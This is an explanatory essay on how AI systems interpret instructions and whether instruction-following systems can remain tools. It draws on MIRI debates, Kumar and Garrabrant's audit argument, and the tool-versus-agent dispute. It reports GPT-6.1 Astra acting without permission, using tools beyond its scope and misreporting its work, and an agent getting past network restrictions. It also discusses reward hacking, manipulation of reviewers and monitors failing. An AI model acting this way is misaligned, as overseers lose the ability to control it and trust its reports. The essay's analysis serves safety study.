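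In the discussion below the Arbital page, someone asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. The reply was that the agent receiving the concept will then optimise for it. So the page assumes that the system has a place for a goal concept, c, and addresses how to put the right one there. The same discussion includes a warning that a separable goal is a much vaguer idea for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Developers of language models usually can't write a new c directly into the model. They train its behaviour and have to infer from that behaviour what governs it.

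Alignment researcher Charlie Steiner addresses the same gap in *the artificial intentional stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "intentional stance" for the way people predict one another from beliefs and desires instead of atoms. Steiner wants AI systems to do the same with a *human model*, an internal means of predicting what people want, approve of or do. He says this model is useless unless it affects the system's planning or motivation, so designers have to access the part that represents "what the humans want" and use it elsewhere in the system. They can access it directly if they know where and in what form the system stores it, or indirectly through questions and examples.

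He also thinks the model of humans can't be a separate module added to a purely physical model of the rest of the world. Someone who wants to eat a strawberry thinks of it as something people can pick up and eat, so the system needs human concepts for objects as well as for the person.

### Steiner's scheme for commands in ordinary language

Steiner later worked out a scheme that would make adoption part of the design, and explained why he wasn't satisfied with it. It has five steps:

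1. Train a network to compress what a system observes into an internal state and to reconstruct the observations from that state.
2. Train it to compress sentences into the same kind of state and to reconstruct the sentences.
3. Use a smaller set of scenes with matching descriptions to line the two up, so that "the letter is in the bin" lands near the states in which the letter is in the bin.
4. Feed in a wish, such as "human values are satisfied", to get a target state g.
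5. Choose the action whose expected result is most like g.

If z(a) is the state the system expects after action a, step 5 amounts to

a* = argmax over a of similarity(z(a), g)

Language is an attractive way to instruct an AI system because it would steer the system towards concepts people use. An image classifier may recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and then miss hairless dogs and mistake other furry things for dogs. Tying a system's concepts to language should make such mistakes less likely, and its understanding of what people want should improve along with its other abilities.

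The main criticism was that the scheme has no protection against Goodhart's law. Suppose the table robot scores ordinary plans correctly, from 0 to 5, but badly misjudges one plan in 10,000 and gives it a 10. The robot will pick a misjudged plan whenever it finds one. The chance of finding at least one is 0.1% if it compares ten plans and above 99.99% if it compares 100,000. More searching therefore makes the robot more likely to pick a misjudged plan, even though its understanding of the wish stays the same.

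The descriptions in step 3 reach the system through something physical, such as a keyboard. The most accurate way to predict them is to predict what someone will type, so the system might satisfy the wish by taking over the keyboard. Steiner answered that the training in steps 1 and 2 works against this, because "a machine is guarding its keyboard" describes such a scene much better than "human values are satisfied". He then noticed that with unlimited computing power the system would also learn the keyboard's role from this training, and he wasn't sure how much that mattered.

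The person who made the Goodhart criticism was not very worried about instructions in general, reasoning that part of understanding a request is knowing not to take it to extremes. People do treat requests this way. In Steiner's scheme, though, all the understanding goes into g, and step 5 then maximizes the match with g, even if the wish was "tidy up, within reason". The moderation has to limit the search itself, which is again a matter of adoption.

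Better checking is a partial remedy. *Goodhart*, a later post on the same problem, gives the example of dolphins that are rewarded for each piece of rubbish they bring and learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainer can inspect the whole pool before rewarding them. Similarly, a person could look in the bin before counting the table as cleared. This works as long as the person can recognise a bad result.

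### What language models changed

Barnett distinguishes three achievements that people tend to confuse. A system *understands* human values if it can work out what people would approve of. People have *specified* those values if they have a function that gives them a usable answer about any outcome. The system *cares* if it acts to bring about outcomes the function rates highly. A system that only understands might lie about its judgements or withhold them, so understanding alone doesn't give people a specification.

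MIRI's researchers, he argues, used to present specification as a hard problem in its own right. One of his sources is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device that makes whatever outcome the user describes come true. The user wants their mother out of a burning building but specifies only her distance from its centre, which leaves out her health and everything else they value about her. The device also has a regret button and avoids any future in which someone presses it. A burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button, so the device accepts the outcome.

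He also cites Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used an example from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares attributed the flood to Mickey's objective, which left out most of what Mickey cared about.

By 2023, GPT-4 answered ethical questions reasonably and usually did what its users meant. Barnett concluded that specification had turned out easier than MIRI expected, so its researchers should also think alignment somewhat easier. He said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected machines to fail to understand them.

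Bensinger and others at MIRI replied that most of the problem has always been getting a very capable system to aim reliably at any chosen goal, and that specifying the right goal is a smaller further step. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language ability so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If he believed that, he would have expected machines to understand English too late to help with alignment. Barnett explains the old pessimism the same way.

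The quotations favour Barnett's account of the history. Soares treated designing the objective and getting the system to pursue it as two separate, unfinished pieces of work. But MIRI's claim that the second was larger is also well documented, including in Barnett's quotations from Soares.

*Natural language alignment* proposes that developers give an advanced model the existing research on alignment, along with a short command to be aligned in the sense that the research is trying to get at. The paper argues that the model, like any listener who shares the speaker's context, can fill in what the command leaves out, using the research, its training text and its own reasoning. This is a response to the usual objection that such a command contains far too little information. Picking out one idea from a million that the model already has takes only about 20 bits.

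Twenty bits are enough to pick out the idea, but they don't ensure that it governs what the model does, because the same bits would pick it out if the command were to write an essay about it. A commenter made a related point about building agents. A language model isn't very good at navigating the world, so developers will combine it with other parts that plan. If they do this in the obvious way, the planning parts may end up exploiting the language model's errors, which would give the agent the same weakness as step 5 of Steiner's scheme.

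In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for agents that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals in ordinary language. A clear advantage is that people can read and correct the goals, but they still have to find out whether the agent acts on them.

An experiment from 2022 supports both sides. OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model presumably knew at least as much about English and people, so knowledge alone hadn't made it helpful, much as MIRI would expect. But fairly modest further training had made a far smaller model follow instructions better.

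Training can also make a model less likely to follow instructions it understands. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model which had learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks went on to sabotage other work. This didn't happen when the developers had told it that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The model probably still understood what its users meant by their requests, but it behaved differently towards them.

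### The disagreement that remains

One can consistently hold that current models usually do what people mean, that people can now ask a model which outcomes are good, and that neither fact guarantees that a much more capable system will behave well. Barnett accepts all three claims, and little in MIRI's replies conflicts with them.

The two sides disagree about what the new specification is good for. Barnett describes the original problem as finding a function that a machine can safely optimise, but he calls a solution adequate if it is about as good as human judgement. A function can meet the second standard but fail the first when a system searches hard for outcomes that score well. An ordinary person judges ordinary outcomes well but can still be fooled by one designed to look good. A function that misjudges one outcome in 10,000 will work very well for answering questions but badly as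 the target for a system that searches through 100,000 plans. Barnett replies that the older essays asked only for the judgements people already make. That may be true, but it doesn't make the function safe to maximise.

They also differ about whether good behaviour will last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI systems would seem safer as they became more capable, until one turned against its makers. Obedience in today's models therefore fits the pessimists' view too. Barnett doesn't think that current models are only pretending, but Bostrom's account doesn't require pretence. A system that wants to make its sponsor happy may use ordinary means for years, until it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

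In another exchange, Barnett made a prediction that people can check sooner. He expected that as models became better at acting on their own over the next few years, they would still accept correction about as readily. His opponent thought prompts and imperfect training would probably stop working on much more independent systems.

Researchers could test this by measuring how often successive models cross limits that each model can state correctly. A rising rate would count against Barnett's prediction, and a flat or falling rate would support it. Even a falling rate wouldn't refute Bostrom, because the treacherous turn he describes comes only after a long period of good behaviour.

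### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model, which was meant to handle complex tasks with less help from people. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. The company described the model as more deceptive than its predecessor.

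The tests turned up three kinds of failure, and each could be either a misreading or disregard:

| What the model did in some tests | If it misread | If it disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without asking for permission | It took the original request to cover the next step | It recognised that it needed permission and went ahead |
| Used outside tools or services when this was unsafe | It didn't recognise the danger, or thought the user allowed the tool | It recognised the limit, but finishing the task counted for more |
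| Gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done | It lost track of its own actions | It knew what it had done and concealed it |

The press reports don't show whether the model misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them, and they give no rates. The model's inaccurate accounts of what it did are the hardest behavior to explain as a misunderstanding, since a model that had misread its instructions as permission would have no obvious reason to hide its actions. These accounts would be stronger evidence of disregard if they came mainly from the tests in which the model had overstepped.

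Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished the task. Jain said it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

A simple calculation shows how training could produce this trade-off in a model that understands its limits perfectly. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point, stopping at a limit earns nothing, and crossing the limit loses 5 points if the grader detects it, which happens with probability q. Crossing the limit to finish the task then earns 1 − 5q on average, which is more than stopping earns whenever q is below 0.2. If the developers raise the reward for finishing to 2 points to make the model more persistent, crossing scores higher whenever q is below 0.4.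 OpenAI's actual rewards may be nothing like these, but the example shows that a model can disregard a limit without any hostility towards the user.

Even if a more capable model misreads its instructions less often, a rise in overstepping doesn't prove that it disregards them more. It may overstep more because it gets far enough to reach more limits. Suppose an older model gives up on half its tasks before it reaches any limit, and crosses one in ten of the limits it does reach. It oversteps in 5% of tasks. A newer model that never gives up and treats limits the same way oversteps in 10%. To compare the two fairly, testers need to measure how often each model crosses the limits it reaches.

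The same caution applies to a result reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. This result and the shelving of GPT-6.1 are some evidence against Barnett's prediction that more independent models would stay about as easy to correct. They are not decisive, because part of the rise may come from greater skill at such attacks, and a model that oversteps may still stop when told to.

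In a separate incident during training, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions. An agent could mistake a gap in its restrictions for permission to go online unless someone has also told it to stay offline.

### Telling misreading from disregard

Testers could separate failures to understand an instruction from failures to follow it by asking a model, before it acts, whether a step is within its authority. Suppose the model reaches a limit in 1,000 tests and crosses it in 100, and in 30 of those 100 it had said the step was allowed. Better interpretation could then prevent at most 30 of the crossings, because in the other 70 the model had said the step was not allowed and took it anyway.

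Even those 70 might not all have the same cause. The model may be able to state the limit when asked, yet not take it into account halfway through a long task. Testers could repeat the tests with a reminder just before the critical step. If the crossings mostly stop, the model had not been taking the limit into account. If they continue, something else outweighs the limit.

The test relies on the model answering honestly. If a model says a step is allowed when it knows otherwise, it will seem to have misread an instruction that it actually disregarded. What the model writes while it works can sometimes help distinguish the two. For instance, Trinh and colleagues could tell from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning that it had sometimes noticed it was stuck before it submitted its work.

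The answer matters for OpenAI, which plans to investigate what caused the regression. If GPT-6.1 Astra mostly misread its limits, stating permissions more clearly and having it ask the user more questions should help. If it understood them and exceeded them anyway, OpenAI will have to change what training rewards or block the forbidden actions some other way.

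## Whether a system that takes instructions can remain a tool

If a robot clearing a table keeps an unopened letter that nobody mentioned, it must have some way to predict what its owner would want, which helps it do good work. The same model of its owner might also predict that the owner will glance at the table afterwards but never look in the bin, which would help the robot hide bad work.

Instructions in ordinary language leave out so much that a system can follow them well only if it can predict people, but that ability also makes it better able to please, mislead or manipulate them. One response is to keep the system from learning about people. Another is to let it understand them but never act, so that it remains a tool.

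### Auditing a transit plan

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) calls for researchers to put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at MIRI.

They imagine using an advanced system to design public transport for a new city. The developers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it in isolation on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data. The system returns designs that look reasonable, with arguments and statistics to support them. The developers have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

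People want a good design, but they can only check whether it looks good to them. If the system knows about roads and timetables but nothing about its reviewers, it can't aim to please them, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. But if it models the reviewers, it may have found a bad design that they would like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exams instead of the subject. As the student's marks improve, they become a worse measure of what the student knows.

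They describe this as a loss of independent audits, because the system's designs already contain information about the people who will judge them. Bayes' rule shows how much that could matter. Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. They also approve 10% of the bad designs from a system that doesn't model them, but 60% of the bad designs from a system that does. The probability that an approved design is good is then:

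- without a model of the reviewers: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93
- with a model of the reviewers: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69

But knowing about people should also help a system design better transport, since it could predict where they travel and how far they will walk. If that knowledge raised the share of good designs from 60% to 90%, an approved design would again be good 93% of the time. Kumar and Garrabrant don't estimate either effect. They show that human models have a drawback, and they say their argument isn't decisive.

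Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. If reviewers reject a strange design and the developers modify the system until its designs pass, the process still favours designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it comes from outside the system and acts less often. Developers might go through ten versions of the system, whereas a planner with a model of its reviewers could compare a million designs before showing them any.

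### Bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that even developers who know how to build a safe system may build a slightly different one through an ordinary programming mistake. They think the worst results are more likely if the faulty system knows a lot about people.

If a mistake reversed the sign of a system's objective, the system would minimise what it should maximise. A system for solving puzzles would avoid solving them, which is harmless, but a system for satisfying human preferences would work to frustrate them.

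A less obvious bug might lead a system to hide its activity or break out of its restrictions. A good model of human psychology makes both easier, because the system can use it to predict what people will overlook. If a system cares about people's values, someone can also threaten those values to get what they want from it. They would have no reason to do this if the system cared only about puzzles.

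They also mention the risk that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and the risk that a system that models people may produce parts that behave like agents, because people are agents. They think the added chance of unwanted agents is small.

A reversed sign would probably show up in the first test, because the system would propose a terrible bus network. The most important bugs leave its answers looking normal, so this argument depends partly on the argument about audits.

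### Tasks that involve people

The transit example also shows why it is hard to keep a system ignorant of people. The city needs a network for people, so even describing the problem requires saying where they live and when they travel. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that abstract puzzles also carry some information about whoever wrote them.

More damagingly, they admit that they don't see how to automate the step from a vague instruction to a correct specification of the task without modelling people. Under their approach, either people or a system that doesn't model people must write the specification.

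So a system without a human model avoids one half of the dilemma but is left with the other. A person who asks it to "serve everyone fairly" has to define "fairly" in terms of routes and minutes and anticipate every exception.

They see two more difficulties. Access to a system that can prove theorems or build things atom by atom doesn't obviously lead to a better future. Also, the best way to make a system capable may be to copy some part of human thought, and that part could contain a lot of information about human preferences. They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should probably decide which at the start.

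### A genie that understands matter

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a compromise in which the system understands materials and technology extremely well but can model minds only in limited ways that its designers have approved. The name refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about the internal details of the mind. A table robot of this kind might know that people usually object when it throws away unopened post, without modelling what they believe or fear.

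The hope is that such a system couldn't deceive or manipulate its programmers and wouldn't create simulated people who can suffer. Limits on what it knows about its own mind might also make self-improvement harder. It could still be useful enough to change the world through technology.

To enforce the restriction, designers need a reliable way to tell when the system is modelling a person or something that people have partly affected. In a city, that covers almost everything, from traffic to a path worn across a park. Arbital considers having human monitors approve each new subject but notes that the system might take up a new one every second.

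Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented below the page that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world were very well coordinated and every other reasonable approach had failed. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if a system is under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm another way.

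His second objection is convincing for deliberate deception but not for the failed audit. A transit planner that favours designs its reviewers like may be doing what its developers trained it to do. It could work well on problems where people can measure the result, and be misleading only where it is judged by their approval.

### How well a system must predict its user

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a longer argument about this below the Arbital page *Task-directed AGI*. They discussed a system that carries out limited orders and consults people as it goes. Christiano compared it with a "pseudo-genie", which consults people only occasionally and otherwise predicts what they would say and acts on the prediction.

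Suppose the original system would ask a question at 1,000 points in a job, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The person would spend more than eight hours answering. A pseudo-genie that asks at one point in 100 and predicts the answer at the rest would need five minutes of the person's time. If one in 1,000 of its predictions is wrong, it will make about one mistake per job.

Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if the original would or if it makes a wrong prediction, and he expected most wrong predictions to do little harm. To avoid killing its user, the system only has to predict that the user wouldn't order their own death, which doesn't require understanding all of human values.

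He also doubted that any system could follow instructions without predicting people about this well. To follow an order to do no harm, for example, it would have to predict what the user would count as harm. Yudkowsky answered that a system could instead try to have few effects of any kind and report the large ones for a person to check. It would avoid many harmless effects and ask many unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't need a precise idea of harm. He thought it would be much easier to get such a system to make a burrito than to get it to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

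Yudkowsky's main worry was that a system that predicts its user correctly might find a proposal that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill the user. This doesn't refute Christiano's comparison, since the original system would get the same mistaken approval by asking. But it shows that asking a real person is not enough protection if the system searches for proposals that person will accept.

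### Oversight of a system's reasoning

By February 2021, when Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, his main reason for avoiding such models had changed. He thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it seemed much harder to tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

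Shah agreed that a system for physics is further from manipulation than one for sales or marketing. But he thought that systems model people to different degrees and that the task usually matters more than the training method.

Keeping a system from modelling people also makes it less safe in one respect. Suppose people train a system to design batteries. Rewarding it only for batteries that work teaches it little about people. Its trainers could also judge the reasoning behind each design and correct a bad method before it causes a failure, but the system would then learn how they think. A developer who wants to avoid that has to give up much of the human oversight of the system's reasoning, and the system may then develop its own very strange way of reasoning.

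Shah guessed that judging the reasoning might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but increase a marketing system's by only about 1%. He said he had made up the figure of ten. The same amount of added information could produce both figures, since a marketing system would already have so much information about people.

He was also more worried about an extremely capable science system than a moderately capable one. If it had goals, it would have a reason to seek resources and learn about the outside world, and it might quickly learn enough about people to act against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever.

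The two disagreed less than this may suggest. Garrabrant gave only a small chance that systems without human models could do enough to keep the world safe, and Shah would have bet against it. They disagreed mainly about the alternative, because Shah was much more optimistic that oversight would catch manipulation. Researchers could test that by secretly training some models to manipulate people and asking inspectors to pick them out from other models that understand people equally well. If inspectors do no better than chance, Garrabrant's boundary looks more attractive, despite its drawbacks.

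### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting what a system does instead of what it knows. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick them into taking its route.

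On his account, tools and agents can begin with the same calculation. Given data D, both look for the action A that scores highest on some measure P:

A* = argmax over A of P(A; D)

An agent then carries out A*, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. The difference matters when P is wrong. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. If the plan to kill everyone scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a tool shows it to someone who can reject it.

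Karnofsky thought that nearly all software works as a tool or easily could, so people should expect very advanced AI to work that way too. He answered three objections:

- A system that improves itself might have to be an agent. He replied that people could stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a better tool.
- Scoring plans may require new data, and collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more.
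- People may build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of safe agents too, so the remedy is better security.

If Karnofsky is right, a system can have a detailed model of humans and still be fairly safe. It would use the model to work out what P should be, but not to get people to accept its advice.

### What a useful explanation requires

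Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that Karnofsky's plan leaves four difficult parts unexplained. The system has to understand what the user wants, predict the world, search through far more plans than it can check, and explain its choice. Understanding the user and explaining the choice both require knowledge about people.

A map explains a route well because people can read maps. The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves by searching billions of positions, and printing them all wouldn't help anyone understand why it made a move. If a system recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might have no way to check its advice.

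To be useful, the system has to select what to say. Yudkowsky thought "explain the plan" becomes much more worrying when designers state exactly what it means. One version would choose the explanation e that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth:

e* = argmax over e of match(user's beliefs after reading e, the truth)

The system is now choosing an output for its effect on a person, much as an agent would, even though the output is only text. Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from a commenter, of how this could go wrong. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells them they will certainly die soon. They despair and end their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

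Karnofsky later suggested that the tool could answer questions about a plan's effects by a fixed method that doesn't try to achieve anything. Yudkowsky replied that every plan has a huge number of effects, and a person asking about them means the ones they care about. Suppose two plans would both save your grandmother from a fire, but one would destroy her music collection. A system that doesn't know people value music may not mention the difference. Listing every effect wouldn't solve this, because a list of a million effects would take more than 11 days to read at one per second.

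Yudkowsky's own proposal has this problem too. A system that reports only its large effects has to predict which ones people would consider large, so it needs a model of people to decide what to report, even if it can do the rest of its work without one.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already overcomes such difficulties. Google Maps doesn't calculate routes the way a person would, yet developers have built an interface that makes its results clear. Yudkowsky pointed out that the program that won a competition to predict film ratings for Netflix combined 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to see why it recommended a film, and neither of them settled the matter.

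Yudkowsky is right that writing a good explanation requires knowledge of people, but the system doesn't have to choose an explanation by predicting the reader's reaction. It could write one explanation in a standard form, using what it knows about readers to decide how much background to give. That creates much less pressure to mislead than writing 100,000 explanations and keeping the one most likely to win approval. The difference is in how the system uses its model of people, so we couldn't detect it from a list of what the system knows.

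He also disputed that tools are the default. Computers move data in memory without human approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People may think software usually waits for their input because that is the kind they notice. When human advice takes too much time or money to get, or adds too little, developers leave it out.

### Plans that would make a tool an agent

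Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool AI's own advice could be to turn it into an agent. The people who ask it for a plan have one especially powerful resource, the AI system itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to make the system an agent with that goal.

Suppose a tool looks for ways to make a city's buses run on time. If dispatchers read its advice every morning and follow most of it, 90% of buses will be punctual, compared with 97% if they let it control the buses and traffic lights directly. The tool will rank direct control first without wanting control, just as Google Maps can recommend the motorway without wanting anyone to take it.

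Armstrong suggested that the tool's plan could create an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool often and always do what it recommends. He added that the tool might be motivated to conceal this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its designers had given it.

Commenters objected that a tool does nothing by default. One argued that being able to reason about its own workings doesn't give a tool goals. Another said that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would be disobeying if it created something that carried on. The reply was that a tool could obey the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" and still suggest a plan that creates an agent.

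The commenters are right about concealment. A system that only ranks plans has no reason to hide one, so that part of Armstrong's argument assumes the agency it is supposed to explain. But his point about the ranking depends only on a search for effective plans and a system that would be effective if it were in charge.

A person can still refuse, but they may not want to if accepting gets them 97% instead of 90%. One commenter asked how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent when every small step seems like a good idea. Karnofsky had proposed a similar gradual process for collecting data, in which people would drop their checks one at a time as the tool proved reliable.

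Designers could tell the system to leave out plans that put it in control, but they would have to define control. Suppose dispatchers must approve every instruction within two seconds. They officially make every decision, but nobody can check a change to a bus network in that time.

### Where each design puts the human model

Several designs try to make a capable system while keeping its ability to understand people partly separate from its ability to act. In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described one he called STEM AI. People would train the system only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect it to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else.

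Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that machines can already do some science this way. He was less confident about general scientific reasoning, because it seems much easier to learn from people than to discover from scratch. STEM AI also requires people to turn a vague request like "find a better battery" into an exact problem, including limits on cost, fire risk and toxic materials.

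*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a capable system that isn't an agent and isn't limited in subject matter. One of its intended uses is to help researchers build even smarter AI, a job that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

Researchers describe two ways to reduce the risk that the system becomes an agent or influences the world in less direct ways. Developers can train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, so training never rewards it for changing anything there. They can also restrict it to *counterfactual queries*, questions about what would happen under conditions that may not hold.

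Suppose 900 people will take a certain train if nobody publishes a forecast, but a published forecast would change some of their plans. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts does best to publish a number that will be correct after people react to it. If several numbers meet that condition, the system can influence how people travel by choosing among them. People could instead give it a counterfactual query, asking how many passengers would take the train if nobody saw the answer. The correct answer is 900 regardless of how publishing it would affect travel, so the system gains nothing from influencing anyone. People can check its accuracy on days when they withhold the forecast.

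These safeguards apply to the system, not to what people build around it. Someone could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, have a program carry out the answer, and report the result in the next question. The whole arrangement would then be an agent, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

A system could also divide the work between a *language front end*, which turns a request into an exact task, and a narrow solver with no model of people. The front end would handle the step that Kumar and Garrabrant couldn't see how to automate, but it would need a model of people to do so.

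Suppose an official asks for a bus network that serves everyone fairly. The front end proposes the shortest average journey within the budget, with every home no more than 400 metres from a stop. The official approves this, and the solver returns a network in which a river with no bridge separates some homes from their nearest stop. The solver exploited a gap in the formal task, but it had no way to choose a flaw that the official was likely to miss. Once the official sees the problem on a map, the front end can change the rule to 400 metres on foot.

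The audit of the network therefore stays fairly independent, but the audit of the formal task may not, because a front end trained on officials' approval may learn to write tasks that sound fair. Officials have some protection because the task is much shorter than the finished network, and they can try it on small invented towns where they know what a fair result looks like. If the front end also explains the solver's result, Yudkowsky's worry about explanations applies to those explanations.

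| Design | What it has to understand | Where the human model sits | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Science and engineering | Nowhere; people supply exact problems | People |
| Behaviorist genie | Matter and technology | In a small set of approved models | The system, on limited orders |
| Karnofsky's tool | The request and its subject | In the parts that interpret requests and explain plans | People |
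| Scientist AI | The world, including people if questions concern them | In its general model of the world | People |
| Front end and solver | People for the front end, the formal task for the solver | In the front end | People, or a program that carries out approved plans |

Knowing about people and acting in the world are separate properties. The behaviorist genie knows little about people but acts, while Scientist AI could know a lot about them and only answer questions. So the dilemma doesn't rule out a tool that takes instructions, but its safety depends on whether anything in the system selects answers for their effect on people and whether anyone connects those answers to actions.

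### Models trained on human text

The systems people use now fit neither recommendation well. They learn from human text, and developers often deploy them as agents.

Karnofsky (2016) named the potential risks of advanced AI as one of the *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had once guessed that experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and the difference between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of them. He changed his view as he got to know AI researchers better. His change of view is evidence about what experts thought, but it doesn't settle whether tools would be safer.

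Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI did well at first. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) asked readers to compare it with a claim by the writer Gwern that agents would be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than tools. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in systems that generate text on request, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. The spread of coding agents since then supports that judgement.

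Karnofsky said in his definition that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action and replace the action with a report. The change was easy to make because they can also replace the report with the action. If a model can list the commands that would fix a program, a few lines of code can run them.

Some people reject this use of the word "agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that agents act with forethought and intention, regulate themselves and reflect on themselves, which machines currently can't do. By that standard, today's systems are all tools. Calling them tools may help keep responsibility with people, but it doesn't change what they can do unsupervised, and a coding system could still delete the wrong file.

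Developers also did the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested, which was to reduce the chance that advanced AI develops models of humans by default. They thought a system trained in a virtual environment would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. Christiano predicted that people wouldn't give up so much usefulness for safety, and so far they haven't.

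Learning from human text also helped models understand requests. One commenter in 2023 said that, with some caveats, getting such a system to follow a user's intent was about as hard as stating that intent in plain English. But another warned that a model could pick up agency and deception from the text and act on them without being told to.

The warning about audits applies more directly now than in 2019. A model trained on human text already contains a lot of information about what reviewers like, and training it on their approval rewards it for using that information. Such training could produce faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its work, though the press reports don't give the cause of those inaccuracies.

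Developers can no longer keep knowledge of people out of these models, but they can still make audits more independent. A city could check the transit plan with a traffic simulator as well as with human reviewers. Suppose the simulator rejects half of the bad designs that get past the reviewers, and none of the good ones. The chance that an approved design is good then rises from 69% to 82% for the system that models its reviewers. The gain lasts only if nobody trains the system on the simulator's results, because the system would then learn to get bad designs past the simulator too.
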